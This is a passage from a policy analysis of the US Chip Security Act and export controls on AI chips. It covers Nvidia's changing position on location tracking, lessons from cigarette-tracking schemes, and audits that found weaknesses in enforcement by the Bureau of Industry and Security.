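| Limits on the mechanisms | None | No kill switches, no location checks that need new hardware |
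| Waiver | None | For harm to US competitiveness, with conditions |
| Record of chips and users | Allowed, using information from licence holders | Allowed, using information from almost anyone in the supply chain |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up draft from July 2025, already appears to soften the bill by replacing requirements for later mechanisms with incentives. The drafts don't record who asked for each change, so we can't attribute all of them to Nvidia. Some changes improve the bill. The ban on kill switches addresses the most serious security objection to the original, which required the secretary to study ways of altering illegally acquired chips. The secretary can also set different rules for different regions, so a buyer in Denmark need not face the same checks as one in Malaysia.

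Letting audits and attestations count as mechanisms matters more, because a company could then satisfy the June text without any chip answering a signal. To use attestations, a company must show that it keeps continuous, secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. This would suit a large American cloud company running its own data centre abroad, where the risk of diversion is fairly low. It would be much harder for a server builder such as Super Micro, which gives up control when it sells a machine. The weak point is that the secretary may also accept attestations from any company he considers reliable.

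The secretary could use the waiver only after finding that the mechanisms unduly burden American competitiveness, that they are inconsistent with national security, and that other export powers have failed to deal with a sufficient volume of untracked foreign chips. He would then have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis. The waiver would be difficult to justify today because there are so few foreign rivals.

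The longer deadline would also give smugglers six more months, in which they would move about 70,000 chips at the CNAS median estimate of 140,000 a year. A tracking rule wouldn't stop all of that smuggling, and it wouldn't cover chips exported before it took effect unless someone later re-exported or transferred them. If the act becomes law in December 2026, the final rule will be due about 31 months after Huizenga introduced the bill.

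One power is stronger in the June text than in the original. The secretary could keep a record of every covered chip's location and current user, and could demand the necessary information from designers, manufacturers, distributors and security firms, as well as licence holders. This is close to the chip registry that researchers have proposed, but the text allows the record without requiring it.

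Scott approved all three bills for the defence package on 3 December, shortly before Huang testified to his committee. People familiar with the negotiations told Eastland that the bills had undergone "minimal changes", and the Chip Security Act was set to require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism". The word "or" suggests that audits would still satisfy the requirement. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, described the measure in stronger terms, saying it would tag any chip that leaves the United States. Leaders expected to release the final text within days, and both chambers still had to pass it. The bills had just cleared the stage when the White House normally asks for last changes.

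### Disputing whether the technology works

When lawmakers introduced the act in May 2025, they said the technology already existed. Foster, a former physicist who has designed chips, had told Reuters that Nvidia had already built much of it into its products, and independent experts Reuters interviewed agreed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the act and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

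Three months before that letter, Nvidia had confirmed to Reuters that its Fleet Intelligence software could indicate which country a chip was in, but it wouldn't elaborate on whether the tool could prevent smuggling. In November 2026, Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said of the act's safeguards, "yeah, of course we can do this," but had never put it in writing. Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm his account, and Foster has an interest in his bill seeming practical.

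Nvidia's actions are better evidence than the disputed conversation. On 30 November it required foreign cloud providers to use location software, so it can't easily maintain that such software is infeasible. Infobae also reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded in September that timed signals would be the cheapest of the bill's options.

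It is fairer to call the method untested than infeasible, because the existing trials don't show how often it would catch a well-funded smuggler who has physical possession of the chip. In a letter published by his office, Senator Tom Cotton argues for the bill while acknowledging that "no tool is foolproof". His position is reasonable because the method should be compared with today's paperwork, which smugglers already forge.

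The dispute may continue after the bill passes. Both versions limit the secretary to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the act becomes law. The June version also ties the rule to the recommendations of a study that he must prepare in "robust" consultation with industry. During the study, a company could argue that the mechanism it already sells is the only feasible one. But Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence generally available in May 2026, so it would be hard to argue that no software check was feasible that December.

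### Lost sales, rival chips and the cost to honest firms

The industry's commercial objections deserve more attention than they usually get from the bill's supporters.

Monitoring would cost chip companies some sales. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office expects BIS to deny more export licences under the act. Sellers also earn revenue from chips that are later smuggled. At the $34,000 per GPU implied by Megaspeed's reported imports, 140,000 smuggled chips would represent about $4.8 billion in sales, though that price covers whole servers, so some of the money goes to server builders. However, packaging and memory suppliers have struggled to meet demand for AI chips, and while that lasts, Nvidia could probably sell most of the same chips to other buyers.

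In August 2026 Nvidia said that its revenue from chip sales to Chinese data centres was near zero, according to *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters report in The Standard. It made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips there in the three months to October, but has told investors not to expect any revenue from the country. Nvidia is also concerned about Southeast Asia. In July 2026 it warned that the proposal to regulate rented computing could have "a material impact on our business". That warning about rental rules gives little reason to oppose location checks, which would not restrict lawful sales in Malaysia or Singapore.

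Nvidia has also argued that there is little diversion to prevent. In early October 2026 it told MIT Technology Review that the diversion found by authorities and the press was insignificant compared with the computing power China already has. Whether that is true depends on two unproven cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had the equivalent of about 2 million H100s at the end of 2025. Known allegations of diversion total about 282,000, or a seventh of that, but only about 30,000, or 1.5%, without those two cases. Nvidia's claim would be roughly right if both cases failed and badly wrong if prosecutors proved them. The claim also leaves out any diversion that nobody has found.

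Another objection is that tracked chips would drive foreign customers to rivals. AMD would have to follow the same rules, so those rivals would have to be foreign, and the realistic ones are Chinese. Huawei was expected to make about 200,000 chips in 2025, far too few to replace Nvidia's foreign sales, but China has planned a large expansion. The objection could therefore grow stronger within a few years, which is a good reason for the annual review of foreign competition in the June text. Sooner than that, buyers who dislike tracking might turn to second-hand Nvidia chips that left the factory before the rule applied, which would raise their resale price.

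Some buyers may prefer tracked chips if these come with easier access. The original bill's preamble raised the prospect of "streamlined and larger shipments" to friendly countries, and under the June text the secretary would recommend ways to relax the controls for chips with security mechanisms. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, interviewed Richard Rudometkin, head of global sales at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois reseller with an office in Malaysia. He said his company would adopt Nvidia's tool "by all means" if that helped its customers get approval. He is only one dealer, but dealers like him would bear the cost.

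Rudometkin was less happy about the November licensing rules. He said that honest customers who had already passed background checks now had to go through "an entirely new layer of compliance", and he worried about "vilifying an entire region". His complaint is about waiting for licences, and a delay of several months could easily cost a small reseller more than any monitoring equipment. Location checks might reduce the problem if BIS gave faster approval to buyers who accepted them. If BIS added the checks without speeding up licences, honest firms would face both the checks and the delays.

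The checks themselves seem cheap. Avellar and Grunewald's upper figure for the landmark servers works out at 62 cents a year for each chip, and Grunewald's audits would cost about $2.50, though both estimates come from people who favour monitoring. CBO found that the act would cost private firms less than $214 million a year, but it counted only what firms that don't need a licence would spend answering the department's requests for information. The law governing these estimates doesn't treat licence conditions as mandates, so nobody in government has estimated what the mechanisms would cost. CBO's estimate of the government's own cost is more useful. BIS would need ten more staff at $240,000 each, or $2.4 million a year, about half of what Banks says Nvidia spent opposing his earlier bill.

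### Supporters with something to sell

The bill's supporters have commercial interests as well. Six companies that track international shipments of sensitive technology signed a letter backing it, according to an NBC News report quoted in Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*. They argued that the bill would make American chipmakers more competitive and close important loopholes. A legal requirement for monitoring would presumably also bring the six companies customers.

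Their claim about competitiveness should therefore carry no more weight than Nvidia's claim that the bill would harm it. Their products could still help, because a tracker in a crate could follow a chip in transit even while the chip is switched off and can't be located by signals sent to it. But smugglers can throw the tracker away when they repack the servers.

If Congress named one tracking technology in law, it would create a market for whoever sold it, which could be a small form of capture by the tracking firms. The June text avoids this by accepting several kinds of mechanism, but that also lets chip companies choose the mildest. The secretary would have to decide which mechanisms work, and would hear mainly from companies that would sell them or have to use them.

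### The cigarette makers' own tracking system

The tobacco industry went further and built the monitoring system itself. In the 1990s and 2000s, governments accused the big cigarette companies of supplying smugglers, who avoided tobacco taxes by diverting lawfully exported cigarettes. In 2004, Philip Morris International settled a dispute with the European Community and member states without admitting liability, agreeing to pay more than $1 billion over 12 years and to track its products better.

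The company developed a system called Codentify, which printed a unique code on each packet at the factory. In 2010 it licensed the system for free to its three largest international competitors, British American Tobacco, Imperial Tobacco and Japan Tobacco International. The four then promoted it to governments as a way to fight smuggling. It appealed to finance ministries with little money because it was ready-made and the industry would supply it cheaply.

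Codentify was flawed because the companies under suspicion would generate the codes and control much of the equipment and data. An inspector could check whether a packet carried a valid code, but a manufacturer could hide part of its output by leaving it out of the system, and governments would have had little independent information to detect this. Researchers at the University of Bath, using leaked industry documents, argued that the companies had also promoted Codentify through third parties that looked independent. In 2016 the companies transferred it to a separate firm, Inexto, which critics didn't regard as independent because former Philip Morris staff worked there.

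The World Health Organization's Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products, a treaty adopted in 2012 and in force since 2018, addresses this danger. Article 8 requires member countries to track cigarette packets, and a government's duties "shall not be performed by or delegated to the tobacco industry". Officials may deal with the industry only as far as is strictly necessary, but governments may make it bear the costs. The treaty thus separates paying for monitoring from controlling it, as the Gujarat experiment did with pollution audits.

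Agreeing on the principle didn't settle what counts as delegation. The European Union started its own tracking system in May 2019. Organisations appointed by each country issue the codes, and the EU limits how much of their income can come from the tobacco industry. Manufacturers still print the codes on the packets, monitored by a tamper-resistant device from an independent supplier. Each manufacturer also chooses and pays the company that stores its data, and proposes and pays the auditor who checks that company, although the European Commission must approve both. Public-health groups argue that this leaves the industry with too much influence and breaches the protocol, while the Commission says its safeguards are enough.

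The critics have a point about the auditors, given what happened in Gujarat when factories chose and paid their own. But the Commission's approval is a check that Gujarat's scheme lacked in practice, and governments now hold copies of the data. The European system seems clearly better than Codentify, though it falls short of the protocol's ideal.

Chip monitoring can't copy the protocol's rule exactly. Governments could exclude cigarette manufacturers because anyone can print a number on a packet, whereas attestation of an AI chip depends on the maker's key and records. Nvidia therefore has to take part in any such check, but it doesn't have to run the landmark servers, hold the only copy of the results or decide which failures to investigate. No court has found that Nvidia took part in smuggling, so there is less reason to exclude it than there was to exclude the cigarette companies. But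 the conflict of interest is similar, because Nvidia would be reporting on its own customers.

### Nvidia's change of position

Nvidia's public position on tracking changed within a few weeks. It had earlier responded to proposals for tracking hardware by saying, "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products," according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*. In October 2026 it was still playing down diversion. On 12 November Huang resigned as chief executive after reports about his relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive who is not related to him, and the board reinstated him 11 days later. The board also set up a committee to oversee national security and export controls.

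On 30 November, Nvidia announced that Fleet Intelligence would be compulsory for foreign neoclouds and promised to appoint a chief compliance officer reporting to Huang and the board. It said it trusted Congress to decide, with the administration, which chips companies may sell to countries such as China and how many. Reuters called this a notable shift for a company that had long resisted tighter controls.

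Nvidia had several reasons to change at that moment, and the public record can't show which mattered most. Huang faced questions from three congressional committees that week. A credit rating agency had warned the company of a possible downgrade, partly because of the diversion allegations. The new BIS rule was already in force, and the Justice Department had sent subpoenas. Nvidia may also have learned something worrying about its customers. Its later conduct will be better evidence than guesses about its motives.

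Some of the announcement does more than protect Nvidia's sales. Nvidia supports legislation to give the November rental rules a firm legal basis. Lawyers had suggested that the rules might be open to challenge, so the company could have tried to escape them instead. Collecting location data could also increase Nvidia's legal exposure under the knowledge standard.

That exposure depends on who sees the data. Nvidia didn't automatically receive it from every customer that used the voluntary version of Fleet Intelligence. If that remains true of the compulsory version, a neocloud with missing chips would be the first to know they were missing, and Nvidia might never find out. An investigator would learn of it only by asking. At the hearing, Scott asked whether companies could be trusted with such technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's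 Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). For now, under Nvidia's scheme, customers would provide part of that oversight themselves.

Nvidia also decides who must take part, and can change its mind. Its limits can look strict and still allow much more than the government's. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia warned neoclouds to keep their Chinese clients to 49%. If that means 49% of capacity, a data centre with 10,000 H100s could follow the advice and rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies, more than six times the level at which BIS requires the data centre's supplier to have a licence. The advice may have been a cautious commercial rule of thumb.

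Nvidia's requirement could still be useful in the meantime, since it could be collecting information long before the Chip Security Act's rule takes effect in late 2027 at the earliest. If Nvidia meant the requirement to make the act unnecessary, it hadn't worked by 3 December, when Scott cleared the bill three days after Nvidia's announcement.

Incumbents would have more opportunity to take over monitoring when BIS writes the rules afterwards. The June text approves timed signals to a "trusted" landmark server without specifying who should run the server or who must trust it. Nvidia already runs such servers, its software is free, and it will have a year more experience than anyone else when the rule is due. BIS, with ten extra staff, would be tempted to simply approve Fleet Intelligence. That would be quick and cheap and might work tolerably well, but BIS would then learn about missing chips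 through a system controlled by the company that sold them.

BIS could accept Nvidia's software and still control the results. It could require raw timing data to be sent to its own servers at the same time as to Nvidia's, run some of the landmarks itself, and occasionally ask a cooperative data centre to unplug a few chips without telling Nvidia. It would also need to make reporting compulsory. The original bill required licence holders to report diversion promptly, whereas the June text only allows BIS to demand a report when a chip fails its check. If BIS didn't use that power, a company could run the whole monitoring system, notice that 500 chips in Johor had stopped responding, and have no duty under the act to tell anyone.

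## How enforcement agencies fall short

Even if Congress required companies to report every chip that stopped responding, someone at BIS would still have to read each report, decide whether it mattered and send an agent. An agency may fail to do this because it has too few people, the firms it checks deceive it, its other duties conflict with enforcement, or politicians overrule it. BIS has struggled with all four. Most discouragingly, in the years auditors examined, it sometimes did nothing about problems its own officers had found.

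### Staff and money

Enforcement officials at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) have more cases than they can handle, according to *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), the July testimony of the Commerce official who heads the bureau. The table combines his figures with 2024 figures from the bureau's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025). The later totals for the whole bureau come from the law firm Torres Trade Law, and the figure of 12 officers abroad comes from Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025).

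| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole bureau | $191 million | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement unit | $86 million | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 247 | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement staff abroad | 12 (June 2025) | 25 | 65 |

The last column shows the $303 million the administration requested for fiscal 2026, but Congress granted about two-fifths of the requested increase. GAO also found that the bureau had no long-term plan for how many people it needed, although its budget had roughly doubled since 2013.

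Officers stationed abroad matter most for chips because they make most of the end-use checks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* counts 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, about 88% of them made by these officers. If there were 12 such officers, each made around 135 checks that year, or two to three a week. *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* (Grunewald, 2025) reported in June 2025 that a single officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, where many of the alleged smuggling routes begin.

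At the same pace, 65 officers could make about 8,800 checks a year across all controlled goods. Grunewald's separate proposal would require private auditors to make about 17,000 inspections a year for AI chips alone. Even with its full request, BIS would fall well short of what he thinks chips require.

Agents in the United States are no less busy. In 2025 they averaged 26 cases each, plus 19 leads that they hadn't yet turned into cases. Many of these have nothing to do with computing. The annual report includes convictions for sending guns to Mexico, aircraft parts to Venezuela and toxins to China.

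### Checks that nobody finished

The Commerce Department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, examined what happens after BIS decides to check a shipment. A specialist in the United States chooses the shipment, and an officer abroad visits the buyer. The specialist then recommends one of three ratings: "favourable" if the buyer is complying, "unfavourable" if something looks wrong, or "unverified" if the officer couldn't complete the check. An unfavourable or unverified rating should put the buyer on a watch list, so that BIS looks harder at its next licence application. An unfavourable rating should also start a preliminary investigation.

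The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (June 2026) covers all 642 visits that BIS approved for goods sent to China and Hong Kong in fiscal 2020 to 2024. Ninety-nine were still open in the bureau's records. Twenty-three of these, for goods worth about $1.75 million, had not taken place. The other 76 were overdue for closing. Specialists had five or ten days to submit results, depending on the rating, but half of the 76 had been open for more than a year.

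Because of the delays, specialists failed to open an investigation in five cases and failed to add 13 sets of buyers with bad results to the watch list. BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. Their software couldn't send reminders, so a supervisor had to open the records one by one to find overdue checks.

BIS accepted both of the auditors' recommendations but objected to their conclusion that it had not taken adequate action on China, on the grounds that visits are only one part of enforcement. The objection is partly fair. The 642 visits covered only about one in 14,600 exports to China and Hong Kong, but many of those exports didn't need checking. The audit also predates the recent hiring. It doesn't show whether any of the neglected visits concerned AI chips, because BIS had the auditors black out the types of goods.

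An earlier audit suggests that the problem went beyond China. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (May 2026) covers checks on goods possibly bound for Russia or Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023. Eight specialists chose which shipments to check, and most of them didn't know about or use the bureau's own selection guide. One looked at transactions up to a year old, and another at those up to five years old. They searched millions of shipping records largely by hand, which a senior official compared to looking for a needle in a haystack.

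Of 157 checks the auditors reviewed, 111 lacked supporting documents in the central system. For seven of these, the specialists couldn't find any documents, not even the officer's trip report. Of 94 unverified checks, 15 never led to a watch-list entry and 19 did only after the auditors asked. One officer reported that a company hadn't responded and had no premises in Hong Kong, where it was supposedly based. The officer recommended putting it on the Unverified List, a public list of foreign parties whose legitimacy BIS can't confirm, but nobody nominated it.

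BIS blamed staff turnover and the heavy workload after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Those problems explain slow investigations better than they explain missing entries, because adding a known name to a list takes little time. In 2020, before the invasion, the inspector general had already reported inconsistent methods and checks left open for years. If the bureau grew without changing these practices, it would make more visits but also lose track of more results.

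Still, almost 20% of the visits ended in an unfavourable or unverified rating, which suggests that the specialists had some idea where to look. BIS had more trouble closing cases. Of the 290 cases relating to Russia or Belarus that it opened in those two years, only seven had closed by the time of the audit. A case usually takes four or five years.

BIS also refused to work out how many high-risk shipments it should check, saying that its priorities change and that a target would push officers to rush. The concern about rushing is reasonable, since a hurried visit might miss a room staged for inspectors. But the bureau is asking Congress for 40 more people abroad, so it should be able to explain how many checks would be enough.

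### Inspectors shown what they expect to see

Even a well-staffed agency can fail if its inspections can't distinguish real servers from replicas. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that the accused showed inspectors replica servers. If so, more visits of the same kind would not have helped much, because replicas could have passed those inspections too.

In the best-known inspection failure of this sort, Iraq hid a nuclear weapons programme without using dummies. Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, and found it where Iraq said it was. Iraq was meanwhile working secretly on enriching uranium for a weapon, partly in other buildings on the same site, which the inspectors had no routine right to enter. After the war, inspectors with much wider powers from the UN Security Council uncovered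 the programme, helped by captured documents and a defector.

The agency then broadened what it looked at. In the early 1990s its board confirmed that it could use intelligence from member states and ask to visit undeclared places. The Additional Protocol, a model agreement from 1997, gave inspectors access at short notice and information about more of a country's nuclear industry. Inspectors also began sampling dust, which can contain traces of enrichment even after an owner has tried to clean them away, and the agency made more use of satellite images and trade records. The protocol applies only to countries that agree to it, and some have not.

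BIS already has access to some broader information, including shipping records and intelligence reports, but outsiders have supplied some of its most important leads. Grunewald describes how TSMC learned from TechInsights, a private research firm, that it had apparently been making Huawei's chips. TechInsights identified the real customer by taking apart a finished product, whereas an inspector who visited TSMC's declared customers might have found real offices and correct paperwork.

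### A department that also promotes trade

BIS is part of the Commerce Department, whose main purpose is to help American business. The department's Commercial Service has staff in embassies around the world whose job is to find foreign customers for American companies. Under the proposal to have owners mail randomly chosen chips to a nearby US office, some of those staff would receive the chips.

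The bureau's goals are mixed too. Its budget request for fiscal 2026 commits it to advancing national security and economic objectives and "promoting continued U.S. strategic technology leadership". It also runs the investigations behind many of the administration's import tariffs. Kessler told Congress that BIS had launched more than a dozen of these investigations and asked for another $20 million for them, compared with $11.7 million for engineers and other experts to support export enforcement.

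The Gulf deals are a stronger example. BIS says it played an important role in negotiating agreements that let the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia buy advanced American chips under security conditions, and its annual report lists them among the year's achievements. If chips went missing there, BIS would have to report the failure of a deal it had helped negotiate and had praised to Congress.

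It's difficult to show that these mixed duties have made BIS lenient towards offenders. Penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, though annual totals depend heavily on when large cases finish. In February 2026 BIS fined Applied Materials, a leading American maker of chipmaking equipment, $252 million, the most the law allowed. The conflict between BIS's duties is easier to see in what the government permits, such as the H200 sales to China. Chips sold under a BIS license don't count as smuggled, even if little is known about how they are used.

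Keeping trade promotion and export control in one agency has advantages, because officials who deal with exporters every day understand the products, and an agency with no interest in trade might refuse harmless sales. But for nuclear power, the United States chose to separate promotion from regulation. In 1974 Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had done both, and gave regulation to a separate body.

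### The supercomputers of the 1990s

The United States has tried before to monitor powerful computers after export. In the early 1990s, exporters needed a licence for any computer above a certain speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), because fast machines help design nuclear weapons. Computer companies lobbied the Clinton administration to loosen the limits, arguing that such machines were becoming too common to control.

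In January 1996 the administration sorted countries into four tiers, the third of which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. A company could now sell a computer of up to 7,000 MTOPS to a civilian buyer in a third-tier country without a licence, but it needed a licence to sell a military buyer there anything above 2,000 MTOPS. The seller had to decide whether a buyer was civilian or military.

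In 1996 Silicon Graphics, an American manufacturer, sold computers to Chelyabinsk-70, one of Russia's two main nuclear weapons laboratories. The company pleaded guilty in 2003, more than six years later. In 1998 GAO examined the administration's looser export limits on such computers and criticised the study behind them, which offered little evidence that exports of the machines could not be controlled. American manufacturers still dominated the market.

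In the defence authorization act for fiscal 1998, Congress required exporters to tell Commerce ten days before shipping a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country, so that other departments could object and force a licence application. Commerce also had to visit every such computer after it arrived. The law went further than the Chip Security Act does by requiring government officials to make the visits themselves.

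Congress couldn't make foreign governments admit inspectors. China had refused their visits, and in 1998 it agreed to allow them only on terms it had negotiated. GAO noted that a visit could confirm where a computer was but usually not what its owner did with it. To learn that, inspectors would have had to study the computer's internal records, which would be expensive and intrusive, and the owner could hide the evidence. In 2004, GAO reviewed Commerce's post-shipment checks more generally and found that officials had checked only a small share of the licences for countries of concern. They often didn't check whether buyers were obeying the licence conditions, and they lacked the technical training to judge.

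Meanwhile presidents kept raising the speed limit, which reached 190,000 MTOPS for third-tier countries by 2002. Much of this was sensible because ordinary computers were getting faster every year. GAO had also concluded in 2000 that the controls were ineffective, partly because a buyer could link many smaller machines to match the performance of a restricted one. The November 2026 rule on rented computing has a similar weakness.

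Access to China has improved a little since then. Kurland (2024), testifying for BIS, told a Senate committee that in 2023 the bureau put 31 parties in China on the Unverified List because their checks had not been scheduled in time. Chinese buyers now risk being listed if checks are delayed, though BIS still can't visit without Chinese cooperation.

### A rule withdrawn before it began

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, and exporters were due to start complying on 15 May. It would have required export licences worldwide, while giving about 18 close allies nearly unrestricted access and limiting how many chips most other countries could buy. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime.

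The rule put friendly countries such as Poland and Switzerland in the restricted group, and BIS, which couldn't keep track of 642 visits, might have struggled with licence applications from most of the world. BIS now calls the rule a "regulatory disaster" that would have suffocated the AI industry. But it would also have given BIS a record of large chip sales to countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. BIS went without that information for 18 months, until its November 2026 rule required licences for sales to both countries.

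The process was also untidy. *BIS export controls 2025 year review and 2026 mid year update*, from the law firm Miller & Chevalier, notes that BIS planned to formally rescind the rule by the end of fiscal 2026, more than a year after telling exporters to ignore it. The planned rescission was tied to the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which aims both to export American AI technology to all willing allies and to strengthen enforcement against diversion.

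Other reversals came from negotiations with Beijing. Axios reported in June 2025 that export controls had become part of the wider US-China trade talks. BIS's annual report lists its April 2025 restriction on Nvidia's H20 chip among the year's achievements, although Washington had relaxed it by July. In September BIS extended its controls to the affiliates of companies on its restricted lists, which would have made it harder for those companies to buy through unlisted subsidiaries. The administration later paused that rule until 9 November 2026, according to Mondaq's *BIS budget request FY2027*.

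An elected government is entitled to change its mind about whom to trade with, and BIS's staff were not at fault for these decisions. The decisions still affect monitoring, because a registry or a network of landmark servers becomes useful only after years of consistent records. Companies have little reason to build reporting systems if they expect the next administration to cancel the requirement. A reporting duty set by an act of Congress is harder to cancel, but the supercomputer case shows that presidents can still make it ineffective by changing the threshold.

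### What each remedy would fix

More funding addresses the staff shortage. In April 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that new agents would pay for themselves through fines (Roll Call, *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS*, 2026). Peters (2026), the head of enforcement, supported this in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* with figures from fiscal 2025, when his unit cost $87 million and brought in about $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution.

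That return is less dependable than it looks. Of the $108 million in civil penalties that BIS imposed in 2025, $95 million came from one company, Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software. Grunewald puts the median annual total since 1996 at $13 million, adjusted for inflation, with civil and criminal penalties combined. If Congress judged agents by the fines they collect, the agents would also have a reason to pursue large American companies before a reseller in Johor that can't pay. The stronger argument for the money is that BIS needs people to make the visits and close the files.

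Peters also wants higher maximum fines. The limit is now twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is more, and he compares this with about $1.2 million per violation under the rules for arms exports. Raising the fixed amount would change little for chips, because twice the value of a $100 million sale is already $200 million. The chance of getting caught matters more. If BIS caught and fully fined one smuggled sale in 20, the expected fine would be 10% of the sale's value, less than the markup in either of the two smuggling deals for which Epoch AI gives prices. Prison also deters people, but only those whom American prosecutors can reach.

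Accredited auditors would also make up for the lack of staff, which is why Avellar and Grunewald favour them. They could help against deception if they test machines instead of reading labels, and if the importer doesn't choose and pay them. But BIS would still have to deal with the problems they find. If one in 50 of the proposed 17,000 inspections raised a concern, the bureau would receive 340 new leads a year. In fiscal 2023 it had 101 bad results from its Russia-related checks and didn't follow up on all of them.

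Whistleblower rewards are the best remedy for deception, because staging a room of fake servers takes several people and any of them could report it. The Senate passed rewards for reporting export violations in May 2026. The original bill, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in April 2025, would pay informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty and protect them from retaliation. A fund filled by violators' fines would cover the rewards and running costs. If an illegal $100 million sale drew the maximum fine, the reward would be between $20 million and $60 million.

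The model is a programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, that has paid informants more than $2.2 billion. In one case, three people shared $83 million for revealing that the brokerage Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money. Insiders could be especially useful in export cases. Grunewald reports that BIS is reluctant to fine a company without evidence that it knew about a violation, and an employee with relevant emails can supply that evidence.

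Informants receive a reward only if the violator pays a fine. If a small foreign reseller moves $100 million of chips and has $2 million left when BIS catches it, the informant gets at most $600,000, and perhaps nothing if the foreign government won't cooperate. Grunewald acknowledges this weakness but argues that many violators, such as TSMC, have enough business in the United States to be worth reporting. Congress could partly fix this by letting the fund pay a fixed reward for information that leads agents to smuggled chips, whether or not anyone pays a fine. The programme also needs enough staff to read tips quickly, because few people will risk their careers for a reward that arrives after a four-year investigation.

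None of these proposals does much about conflicting duties or political reversals. Grunewald discusses letting private citizens sue violators on the government's behalf and keep part of the penalty, which might do more. Such suits produced about 90% of the $2.2 billion that the government recovered in 2022 under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding it. They would allow a case to start even if BIS did not want to bring it, although the Justice Department can ask a court to dismiss them. A federal judge in Florida ruled such suits unconstitutional in 2024, and the government appealed.

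Outside scrutiny has already had some effect at little cost. Besides the late watch-list entries from the Russia checks, the auditors' questions led BIS to list or begin investigating the Chinese parties it had overlooked, and to flag for closer scrutiny the buyers it had never visited. The inspector general can't order BIS to act, and the president can dismiss him, but he can publish what the bureau has left undone. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *OAE FY 2026 Work Plan* includes an audit of how BIS oversees exports of advanced computing to the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, the two countries whose deals BIS helped negotiate.
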